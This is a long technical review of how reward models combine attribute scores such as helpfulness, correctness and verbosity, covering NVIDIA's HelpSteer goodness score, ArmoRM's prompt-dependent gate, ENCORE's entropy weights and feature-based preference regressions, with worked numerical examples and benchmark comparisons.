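RewardBench tests whether a model can spot differences that the benchmark's designers consider clear, which is not quite the same as predicting human rankings. An optional fifth section uses older datasets of human preferences, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%, according to Lambert and colleagues. The two HelpSteer2 models scored 67.4% and 66.5% on this section, while several rivals scored above 70%. NVIDIA's team thought the rivals had probably been trained on other parts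 of the same datasets.

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. By May 2025 the best models exceeded 95%, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considered RewardBench no longer relevant for comparing them. It also pointed out that formatting reveals some of the preferred answers, since the chosen solutions to mathematics problems put the result in a box and the rejected ones put it after a heading. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with new prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

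### The goodness score

To train a language model, NVIDIA's team had to turn the five predictions into one reward. It used a weighted sum that it called the goodness score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity have no weight. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated the chosen from the rejected responses in RewardBench, rather than fitting them to rankings by HelpSteer2's annotators or anyone else. RewardBench contains many pairs of correct and faulty solutions, so it presumably favours a high weight on correctness, regardless of what people want from a chatbot. Because RewardBench was used to choose the weights, it is also no longer an independent test of the weighted sum. The risk of overfitting is small, though, because only the two ratios between the three nonzero weights affect a ranking.

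The team generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a language model to prefer the response with the highest goodness score to the one with the lowest. It also used goodness as the reward in reinforcement learning, after subtracting the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by their standard deviation. A reward gap of 1 therefore means that two responses are one standard deviation apart. Unlike a Bradley-Terry gap, it does not correspond to any particular share of raters preferring the higher-scoring response.

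Suppose response A has ratings of 4 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and response B has ratings of 2, 3 and 3.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 × 0.65 = 2.60 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 4 × 0.45 = 1.80 | 5.20 |
| Response B | 2 × 0.65 = 1.30 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.40 | 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 | 5.05 |

A wins, although it is mostly wrong. Its 2-point lead in helpfulness and 1-point lead in coherence add 1.75 to its margin over B, and its 2-point deficit in correctness subtracts 1.6. If B's coherence were also 4, B would score 5.5 and win. The result therefore depends on one point of coherence, which annotators rated much less consistently than helpfulness or correctness.

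The result depends just as much on the exact weights. A wins when correctness has a weight of 0.8, but B wins if that weight is above 0.875. Finding out whether people would choose A requires knowing the weight to within a few hundredths, or asking them about pairs like this one.

### Why the data hardly test this trade-off

HelpSteer2 contains almost no responses like A, which has a helpfulness of 4 and a correctness of 1, because the two ratings have a correlation of 0.943. A straight line through the ratings, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, predicts a helpfulness of about 1.0 for a response with a correctness of 1. Responses typically lie about 0.4 points from this line, while A lies 3 points above it.

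Now suppose an analyst had human rankings of these responses and tried to fit the two weights. The correlation r inflates the variance of each weight by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which is about 9 here, so the standard errors triple. If uncorrelated attributes would give the weight of correctness a standard error of 0.05, here it would be 0.15, and the analyst couldn't distinguish 0.8 from 0.65 or 0.95. (The published correlation is between ratings, not between differences within pairs, so 9 is only a guide.)

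The sum of the two weights can still be estimated precisely. Because the attributes tend to rise and fall together, the variance of the estimated sum is about half what it would be without the correlation, while the variance of the estimated difference is about 17 times as large. Weights of 0.65 and 0.8 would therefore predict nearly the same rankings on this data as weights of 0.8 and 0.65, or perhaps even 1.45 and 0. The predictions differ for A and B, but the data lack pairs of that kind.

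Some of the correlation comes from the choice of attributes. The helpfulness rating covers the whole response, and an answer full of errors is seldom helpful, so a sum that includes both helpfulness and correctness counts correctness twice. The weight on correctness is also hard to interpret as the effect of raising correctness while helpfulness stays fixed, since correcting an answer normally makes it more helpful. The same person gave all five ratings, so a good overall impression may have raised every one of them.

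Wang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the first HelpSteer dataset and found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it explains 72.7% on its own, and the other three attributes add only 0.3 percentage points. The paper reports that each attribute makes a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 responses even a very small effect can be significant.

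The other 27% might come from noise, nonlinear terms, interactions between attributes, or attributes that nobody rated. Each response had only one annotator, so we can't tell from the data how much is noise. Adding a term for correctness times coherence to the regression would at least have tested one interaction. For the later dataset, Wang and colleagues list the uneven representation of attribute combinations as a limitation, and warn that a model might do well on some combinations and worse on others.

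### Weights from another pool of responses

The two datasets use the same five attributes and the same scale, so comparing them shows how much the relation between helpfulness and the other attributes can differ from one dataset to another. Each slope in the table is the average rise in helpfulness per one-point rise in an attribute, calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations. The slopes were calculated for one attribute at a time, so they are not the weights in a weighted sum of the attributes.

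| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Slope, HelpSteer | Slope, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The correlation between coherence and helpfulness was lower in the second dataset, but a one-point difference in coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness than before. Wang and colleagues say the correlation probably fell because most responses in the second dataset were coherent. An attribute that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness, however much people care about it. Anyone who used correlations as weights would therefore have given coherence less weight just because the models had learned to write clearly.

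The team also took the lower correlations of complexity and verbosity as a sign that these attributes influenced annotators less. This interpretation fits verbosity, whose slope also fell, but not complexity, whose slope rose slightly.

The fall for verbosity has at least four possible explanations. Responses averaged 497 characters in the first dataset and 1,493 in the second, and extra detail may add less to answers that are already long, which would make the relationship curved. Verbosity may also have correlated with correctness in the short answers, because the shortest ones left out relevant facts. The prompts changed from business tasks, such as summarising a document, to ordinary chat, and people may want different amounts of detail in each. About 200 annotators produced the first dataset and about 1,000 the second, and the two groups may have had different tastes.

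Correlations alone can't distinguish between these four explanations, but each is a reason to check weights before reusing them on a different pool of responses. The team had a similar experience with SteerLM, its method for training a language model to produce responses with requested attribute scores. With the first dataset, the team requested the maximum score of 4 for both complexity and verbosity. With the second, whose responses were longer and more complex, requesting 2 gave better results.

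### Attribute ratings compared with direct preferences

After rating the two responses to each prompt, HelpSteer2's annotators also compared them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these judgements, which run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They correlate strongly (0.90) with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. But when both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The derived ranking had excluded these pairs as ties.

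The team had both kinds of judgement on the same responses, so it could compare training methods fairly. It trained every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested each one on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, pairs weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
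| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Further adjusting the last model raised its score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues concluded that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the training uses all the information in them, and that the two complement each other. They also noted that a model that predicts only helpfulness needs no weighted sum and avoids conflict between the five objectives.

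Most of these differences are small. With only a few hundred pairs in some categories, the standard error of an overall score is about 0.6 points, as large as the gap between the first two rows. The results suggest that the four specific attributes did not noticeably improve the ranking of responses once the model had learned helpfulness. This is not surprising, since helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. The comparison doesn't test additivity, because a large network that predicts helpfulness can represent any interaction between the other attributes internally.

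Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, SMORM, on comparisons and ratings at once in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference. SMORM's two output layers share one language model, so both shape the same internal features. One layer learns a single reward from comparisons, and the other learns attribute scores from ratings. SMORM converts the attribute scores into a reward by averaging them with equal weights.

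In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral, HelpSteer2's ratings and 40,000 comparisons from another dataset. The model scored 66.0 on RewardBench when trained only on the ratings and 68.5 when trained only on the comparisons. After joint training, the average of the attribute scores reached 79.9 and the single reward reached 77.8. Part of the gain may come from more data, because joint training used both datasets. In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, they avoided this problem by deriving the comparisons from HelpSteer2's own ratings. Joint training then raised the attribute average from 51.3 to 56.8, where guessing would give 50. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model had reached 88.8 with the same ratings, so the size of the network and the details of training matter far more here than the form of the sum.

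Zhang and colleagues also prove that a response with a high single reward must have an attribute average above a certain level. The proof assumes that the attributes, taken together, are positively correlated with people's preferences in the data, and it would hold even if the attributes interacted. A response can meet a bound on the average and still score low on one attribute. For example, a response that scores 1 for correctness and 4 for each of the other four attributes averages 3.4.

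### What NVIDIA did with attributes afterwards

NVIDIA's next datasets dropped the five scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued in *HelpSteer3* that fixed dimensions might not capture everything people notice about a response. For example, a low correctness score does not show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. Their annotators instead wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on how helpful a response was, and other annotators used the feedback to edit the response. The team trained one model to write such feedback and another to make the edits.

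HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset for training reward models, has 40,476 pairs of responses, each with one overall preference from −3 to 3 and a short written reason. The annotators for programming tasks had worked as software engineers, and those for science had relevant degrees. Their instructions still include attributes but don't specify weights. For code, annotators had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and each annotator decided how much this mattered relative to everything else. Wang and colleagues reported that reward models trained on this data reached accuracies of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder benchmarks, about 10 points above the best earlier reward models.

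A few months later, NVIDIA returned to named attributes in a different form. *RLBFF* (2025) extracts principles with yes-or-no answers from human feedback and trains a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle. Users can choose the principle when they run the model, so the list of attributes is no longer fixed. Someone who cares about several principles still needs a rule for combining the answers.

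## ArmoRM: attribute weights that change with the prompt

NVIDIA's goodness score gives correctness the same weight whatever the user asks. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued that fixed weights are too rigid. They wrote that safety should count heavily for a prompt that could easily draw an unsafe response, and much less for a request for help with a maths problem. Their model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), computes new weights for every prompt.

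Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect a ranking, so if every answer to a maths problem is equally safe, the weight of safety makes no difference unless the predicted safety scores contain errors. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.7 and correctness a weight of 0.2, and the model scores one maths answer 0.1 too low for safety. This lowers the answer's total score by 0.07, as much as a 0.35 drop in its correctness score would. A fixed safety weight that is high enough for dangerous requests therefore gives small errors in the safety scores a large effect on other prompts.

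### Nineteen scores from a frozen model

ArmoRM starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Wang and colleagues froze this network, which turns each prompt-response pair into 4,096 numbers. They then added a linear layer that computes 19 attribute scores as weighted sums of those numbers. Only the new layer needed training, so they could fit it by ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

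The training ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples. The first HelpSteer dataset supplies the five attributes that NVIDIA used. UltraFeedback, the largest source with 240,000 examples, supplies five more, including truthfulness, honesty and an overall score. The other nine attributes are a yes-or-no judgement of safety, five attributes of computer code and three more scores for overall quality.

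The team rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. Each example has ratings for only some attributes, and the regression ignores missing ratings. Helpfulness appears twice because human annotators rated it in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback, following different instructions. ArmoRM's scores therefore reflect a good deal of AI judgement as well as human judgement.

### Subtracting verbosity

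Most of the 19 scores tend to rise with verbosity, so adding them up would reward long responses. ArmoRM corrects for this before it combines them:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own λ. As λ increases, the adjusted scores of verbose responses fall relative to those of terse ones, and the correlation between adjusted score and verbosity goes from positive through zero to negative. The team set each λ at the point where this correlation is zero across the responses in UltraFeedback. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the responses on two scores rather than the scores themselves.

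Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness. A response with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.6 has an adjusted score of 0.5. Another with a helpfulness of 0.7 and a verbosity of 0.2 has an adjusted score of 0.6, so it now ranks higher.

This correction treats the whole association between verbosity and quality as bias. If longer answers in UltraFeedback were more helpful partly because they contained more useful information, the correction penalises that information too. Each λ is also the same for every prompt, although a yes-or-no question and a request for a detailed essay call for different lengths. And zero correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback doesn't guarantee zero correlation for responses from other models.

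### A gate that reads only the prompt

A second, smaller network, the gate, sets the weights. It takes the 4,096 numbers that the frozen model computes at the end of the prompt, before any response, and passes them through three hidden layers to produce 19 weights. The last step, a softmax function, makes the weights non-negative and makes them add up to 1. The reward is then

reward = g₁ × a₁ + g₂ × a₂ + … + g₁₉ × a₁₉

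where a₁ to a₁₉ are the adjusted scores and g₁ to g₁₉ are the gate's weights for this prompt. Machine-learning researchers call such an arrangement a mixture of experts, with each attribute score as one "expert".

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on roughly a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets, keeping everything else frozen. They used the Bradley-Terry formula but first multiplied the reward by a scale factor β, which started at 100 and changed during training. This is necessary because the scores run from about 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the rewards of two responses may differ by only 0.01. Without β, the formula would turn that gap into a 50.2% preference, however clear the choice was to the raters, while a β of 100 raises the preference to 73%.

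The softmax also makes the gate's weights positive shares of a fixed total, so giving safety more weight means giving something else less. Raters may choose very consistently between maths answers but waver between poems. The gate can't reflect this by raising all the weights for maths, and β is the same for both. Because the weights are positive, an attribute can't count against a response, even for prompts where people dislike it. The exception is verbosity, which the correction subtracts from the other scores.

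### The same scores in opposite orders

This example uses invented numbers and three attributes instead of 19. One user asks how to build a mortar, and another asks for help with a physics exercise about the path of a mortar shell. Each prompt has two responses, a full answer and a cautious, partial one. The two full answers happen to have the same scores as each other, and so do the two partial ones. The full answer to the physics exercise scores low for safety only because it describes firing a weapon.

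| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the mortar request | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Cautious answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Weights for the physics exercise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| Cautious answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

The cautious answer ranks higher for the first prompt and the full answer for the second. Fixed weights would rank the two answers the same way for both prompts, so one of the rankings would be wrong.

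For any single prompt, though, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. In the physics exercise, raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. If people like a patient explanation of a correct solution but resent one of an incorrect solution, no choice of weights can represent that preference, and the gate can't adjust the weights to the response because it doesn't take the response as input. ArmoRM therefore lets the importance of each score depend on the prompt, but not on the other scores. It also gives every user the same weights for a given prompt.

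Interactions can still enter through the scores. The network that predicts the scores processes the whole response, and several of the 19 attributes are overall judgements. When GPT-4 gave a long wrong answer a lower overall score than a short wrong one, ArmoRM could learn to predict that score. So even a perfect fit to human rankings would not show that people's preferences are additive in correctness, tone and length.

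### What the benchmark results can show

ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench at its release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models. Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network.

| | Bradley-Terry | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
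| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference datasets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM averages 90.8 on the four main categories alone, which places it between NVIDIA's two HelpSteer2 models, both many times larger. But it does no better than the model it started from on the older datasets, which record ordinary human preferences.

Both models in the table compute the same 4,096 numbers for a response, so the gain of 5.4 points must come from what ArmoRM adds: new attribute ratings, a new round of training on preference pairs, the verbosity correction and the gate. The pairs included 80,000 on step-by-step mathematics, which may explain part of the improvement in Reasoning. Wang and colleagues credited the gain to the design of ArmoRM and its gate, but they didn't report results for a version with fixed weights trained on the same data, which would be needed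 to show that the gate matters.

ArmoRM is not among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2, the lowest of which scores 72.5. The list does include URM, a later 8-billion-parameter model that predicts HelpSteer2's five attributes and combines them with a similar gate. URM scores 73.9, and the reward model it was built on scores 73.1. Both score about 70% on *RM-Bench* (2024), but URM is 6 points better on the hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more attractive style, and 5 points worse on the easy ones. Like ArmoRM, URM was trained on additional data, so even these small differences may not come from the gate.

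### ENCORE: weights from the spread of ratings

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a gate with simpler weights more directly, though only for safety. They chose ten safety rules, such as a rule against stereotyping people by race or gender, and had Llama 3 70B rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs against each rule. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the ten ratings and tried several ways of combining them.

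| Weights | Accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.2 |
| Equal | 85.5 |
| Gate, as in ArmoRM | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 |

The gate ranked about 4 more of the 740 test pairs correctly than equal weights did, a difference well within chance. But this comparison puts the gate at a disadvantage because all ten attributes and all the prompts concern safety, so there were no prompts, such as maths problems, for which it could lower the weight on safety in favour of other qualities.

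ENCORE sets each rule's weight from the entropy of its ratings, without using anyone's preferences. Entropy is zero if every response has the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. A rule whose ratings have entropy H gets a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), and the weights add up to 1. For example, a rule whose ratings spread evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33, so its weight is 1.9 times the first rule's. With five levels, no rule can have more than about 2.2 times the weight of another, so ENCORE's weights stay fairly close to equal.

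Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with higher entropy predicted less accurately which response people preferred. The correlation across the ten rules was −0.93. They suggest that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing. But evenly spread ratings can still put every pair in the right order, and ratings can be concentrated on one value because the attribute hardly varies. In HelpSteer2, most responses scored near the top for coherence, so ENCORE would presumably give coherence a high weight, although annotators agreed much less about it than about correctness.

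The paper also offers a proof that training would give a maximum-entropy rule almost no weight. The proof depends entirely on the assumption that such a rule does not rate preferred responses above rejected ones, and high entropy does not imply this.

ENCORE's lead over equal weights is about 22 pairs, about 17 of them from one task, Do Not Answer, which has only 136 pairs. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the network that ArmoRM uses, ENCORE scored 83.1, random weights 80.6 and equal weights 77.7, so equal weights are evidently a weak baseline there. Entropy may be a useful guide to which of an AI judge's ratings to trust, at least for safety rules, but it does not measure how much people care about each rule. The resulting weights are also the same for every prompt.

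### Testing the attribute labels

Wang and colleagues designed ArmoRM partly to let people see why a response scored well. They argued that if 60% of a score came from length, a developer could notice the bias and remove it. This requires each of the 19 attribute scores to measure the attribute it is named after.

An independent audit, posted on an online forum in 2026 without peer review, tested how distinct ArmoRM's 19 scores are. It ran ArmoRM on 1,600 responses (800 pairs) from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless responses, and calculated the rank correlation between every two scores. Of the 171 correlations, 25 had an absolute value above 0.7. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, and 0.77 between complexity and verbosity. The audit concluded that the scores fall into roughly five groups.

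Such correlations can occur even when the labels are right. Accurate measurements of height and arm span are also highly correlated, because tall people have long arms. In the HelpSteer data that ArmoRM learned from, human ratings of helpfulness and correctness are highly correlated, so a model that predicted these ratings perfectly would reproduce the correlation.

The audit also found that the 19 sets of weights in ArmoRM's linear layer overlap very little, and that this overlap explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations between the scores. The scores therefore draw on mostly different combinations of the 4,096 numbers, but the numbers themselves rise and fall together from one response to the next. The audit hypothesized that the language model acquired this pattern in its original training.

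Pairs of responses that differ mainly on one attribute provide a better test. The audit selected HelpSteer2 pairs whose human ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by at most 1 point on each of the others. It then measured how often ArmoRM's score for that one attribute was higher for the response that people had rated higher on it.

| Attribute | Pairs | Matching score is correct |
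|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 200 | 95% |
| Complexity | 35 | 86% |
| Coherence | 82 | 67% |
| Helpfulness | 200 | 67% |

The labels for verbosity and complexity seem to fit well. The evidence for helpfulness is weaker, because on the same 200 pairs the scores labelled safety and instruction following were right 71% of the time. This suggests that the helpfulness score measures nothing very specific, though with a standard error of about 3 points it doesn't show that those two scores predict helpfulness better. The test is also imperfect, since a response that is 2 points more helpful may still be 1 point more correct.

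The audit's most striking result is less informative. On the HH-RLHF pairs, only one of the 19 scores picked the preferred response at least 65% of the time, the audit's threshold for validity, and the helpfulness score did so only 43% of the time. This test measures whether an attribute predicts people's overall choices, not whether its label is right. A perfect measure of verbosity would fail if raters preferred short answers. The audit also used the first 800 pairs in the dataset instead of a random sample. If many of them came from the part where annotators chose the less harmful response, a low figure for helpfulness would be unsurprising, because the rejected response would often be the one that helped with a harmful request. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 scores passed the same threshold.

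The audit has a more basic problem with attribute names. Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, which documents ArmoRM, lists all 19 attributes. Engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness are not among them, yet the audit reports results for all four. The audit therefore mislabeled at least four scores, and its findings about them are not evidence about ArmoRM's own labels. The five HelpSteer attributes do appear in both lists, and the result for verbosity would be hard to explain if the audit had mixed them up.

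Even if all the labels were right, the gate's weights would be hard to interpret. As with fixed weights, a small weight on correctness doesn't mean that correctness matters little for a prompt, because helpfulness and correctness are so highly correlated.

In an example from the documentation, a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". For one response, ArmoRM's predictions for the five HelpSteer attributes are all within about 0.7 points of the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. But the attribute with the largest weight for this prompt is the complexity of computer code, at 0.20, followed by verbosity at −0.11 and instruction following at 0.08. ArmoRM learned the code score from ratings of programming answers. The gate is trained only to predict people's choices, regardless of how the scores are labeled, so on a list of adjectives the code score presumably tracks some other quality that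 helps with that prediction.

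## Preference predictors built from lists of readable features

ArmoRM's gate computes new weights for every prompt, so there is no single list of weights to check. Other research groups use a short, fixed list. They score each response on attributes with plain names, usually called features or properties, and use logistic regression to predict which of two responses people prefer. This is again the weighted sum with the Bradley-Terry formula, but language models now do most of the scoring, and some of the studies compare the sum with a black-box reward model.

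### Fourteen scores from a prompted language model

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 features of a response, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and enough detail. A language model scores each response from 1 to 10 on each of these, and the response's length is a fourteenth feature. For faults such as bias or repetition, a 10 means the response has none.

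The team took 20,000 preference examples from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from SHP, a dataset based on Reddit. It rescaled each feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, subtracted the scores of one response from those of the other, and fitted the weights with a penalty on large values. It did this once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model. For comparison, it trained a black-box reward model from Flan-T5-XL.

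Go and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 16 responses, then asked another language model, Claude 2, whether the pick was better than a random response from the same 16. The table gives the share of comparisons that the pick won. Go and colleagues did not report how often these models predict held-out human choices.

| | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
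| 14 features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Black-box model | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows are a fair comparison because both models use the same network and data. The feature-based model scores 15 points higher on HH-RLHF, where each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference on SHP could easily be due to chance.

Most of the lead on HH-RLHF comes from a single feature, though. Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness score alone won 70.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the six most important features and 74.2% for all 14. Asking an existing language model one question thus worked better than training a black-box network on thousands of comparisons, and the team suspected that its dataset was too small for the network. The choice of judge may also have helped the features, because Claude 2's instructions covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail,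 all of which closely resemble features on the list.

A model with 14 weights has the advantage of being stable. When the team fitted two models of each kind to separate halves of the data, the feature models still agreed on responses that one of them had picked as the best of 256, while the black-box models agreed less. About 500 comparisons were enough to make the feature models consistent.

### How to read one weight

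With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights on HH-RLHF are 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail, 0.187 for factuality and 0.184 for readability.

The detail coefficient, 0.235, applies to a difference of one standard deviation in the detail score, which the paper's examples imply is about 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. If response A scores one standard deviation higher than B for detail and they tie on the other 13 features, A's reward is 0.235 higher. The odds that a rater prefers A are then e^0.235, or 1.26 to 1, which is a 56% chance.

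The gain in percentage points depends on the other features. If they already put A ahead by a reward gap of 1, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, and the extra detail raises the gap to 1.235 and the chance to 77%. That is a gain of 4 points, compared with 6 when the other features are tied, although the extra detail multiplies the odds by 1.26 in both cases.

The unit also affects which feature seems most important. One standard deviation of helpfulness is nearly 3 points on the ten-point scale. Per point, the weights are 0.086 for helpfulness and 0.116 for detail, so helpfulness ranks first in the published list only because its scores vary more.

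A large weight on a feature also has no effect when both responses have the same score for it. In an example from Go and colleagues, a user asks what one can create with Java programming. One response is that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other is only "Robots". The paper lists five of their scores.

| Feature | Difference in score | Weight | Contribution to the reward gap |
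|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Readability | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Considers the context | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The contributions add up to about 0.93, which would give the longer answer a 72% chance if the other nine features were tied. Factuality contributes the most, despite having a smaller weight than helpfulness or detail. The standardised scores imply that GPT-3.5 gave "Robots" 2 out of 10 for factual correctness and the longer answer 10, even though "Robots" isn't false, since people do program robots in Java. At least for this pair, the factuality score evidently measures something closer to overall quality, so its weight can't be read as a preference for factual correctness alone.

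Changing the scorer changes the weights, even though the human choices and the questions to the scorer stay the same.

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Across all 14 features, the rank correlation between the two lists of weights is only 0.27, although the team described the order as generally consistent except for a few features. Detail and factuality rank similarly in both lists, but most of the other features do not.

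The negative weight on readability doesn't show that raters disliked readable responses. Most of the features are positively correlated, and the list also contains "easy to understand", which has a weight of 0.124 with Flan-T5-XL. A response that improves equally on both gains almost nothing in predicted score. The regression can shift weight between two correlated features with little effect on its predictions, as with helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

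### Users and language models judging the same pairs

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary users' choices between responses, using about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to two models at once and vote for the better one. They sorted the prompts into ten kinds, such as advice, code and creative writing, plus a group of unsafe requests, and fitted separate feature weights for each of the 11 groups. They also had 32 language models choose between the same responses and fitted weights to those choices.

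The list has 29 properties. GPT-4-Turbo rated responses from 0 to 3 on most of them and counted minor, moderate and severe errors. Some properties, such as whether a response supports an opinion the user has expressed, apply only to certain prompts.

The regression uses only the direction of each difference, coded as +1 if the first response is better on a property, −1 if it is worse, and 0 for a tie. In one example, where a user asks for a one-day Paris itinerary without museums, GPT-4-Turbo found one moderate error in the shorter response and four in the longer one. The regression treats this the same as one error against two. A difference in length counts only if the shorter response has less than 70% as many words as the longer one.

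This coding makes the weights easy to interpret. Applying the logistic function to a weight gives the chance that a response wins if it is better on that property and tied on all the others. However, the coding does not distinguish small differences from large ones.

The fitted models matched 78.1% of the users' choices and 86.8% of GPT-4-Turbo's, averaged over the groups. Li and colleagues do not state that these pairs were held out, and with 29 weights and only 400 pairs in most groups, accuracy on the fitting data would overstate accuracy on new pairs. They did not compare the fitted models with a black-box model.

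Their best-known finding is that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is. The table shows the average chance, across the groups, that a response with fewer errors of one kind wins, all else equal.

| | Users | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

For severe errors, these percentages correspond to weights of 0.53 and 1.16. Part of the difference arises because a crowd of users chooses less consistently than a single model, which shrinks all the users' weights. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4-Turbo has much stronger preferences than people for the properties it favors.

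Ranking the properties within each set of weights avoids this problem and supports a milder version of the finding. Having fewer severe errors ranks in the top three for GPT-4-Turbo in all 11 groups and for users in 8. The exceptions are advice, functional writing and code. For code, users favoured novelty, rich information and length.

A second difficulty is that GPT-4-Turbo both labeled the errors and voted. If it wrongly labels something as an error, its vote will probably reflect the same mistake, but a user's vote won't. Four of the paper's authors checked its lists of errors for 100 responses and agreed with 75 of them.

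Scoring mistakes can shrink a weight considerably. Suppose people choose the more correct response 80% of the time, so the true weight is log(80/20), or 1.39. If the scorer identifies the more correct response in only 75% of pairs, the response with the better score wins in 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%, of pairs. The fitted weight is then 0.62, less than half the true one. Users may also have missed many factual errors, since checking facts takes time, and the regression can't distinguish these from errors they saw but didn't mind.

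Users also disliked responses that admit limits. This property was among their three least favourite in 9 of the 11 groups, and the dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and for conversation. The definition covers any statement such as "I cannot do something", which presumably includes many refusals, so the result doesn't show that people object to honest uncertainty in an otherwise full answer. When a prompt expressed an opinion, users most favoured responses that supported it, while GPT-4-Turbo most favoured responses without severe errors.

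The weights vary considerably between kinds of prompt, as one would expect if preferences depend on context. But with 400 pairs, the weight of a property on which half the pairs differ has a standard error of roughly 0.15, or about 4 percentage points, so small differences between groups may be due to chance. People who ask for code may also have different tastes from people who want to chat, which would make the weights differ between groups even if each person applied the same weights to every prompt.

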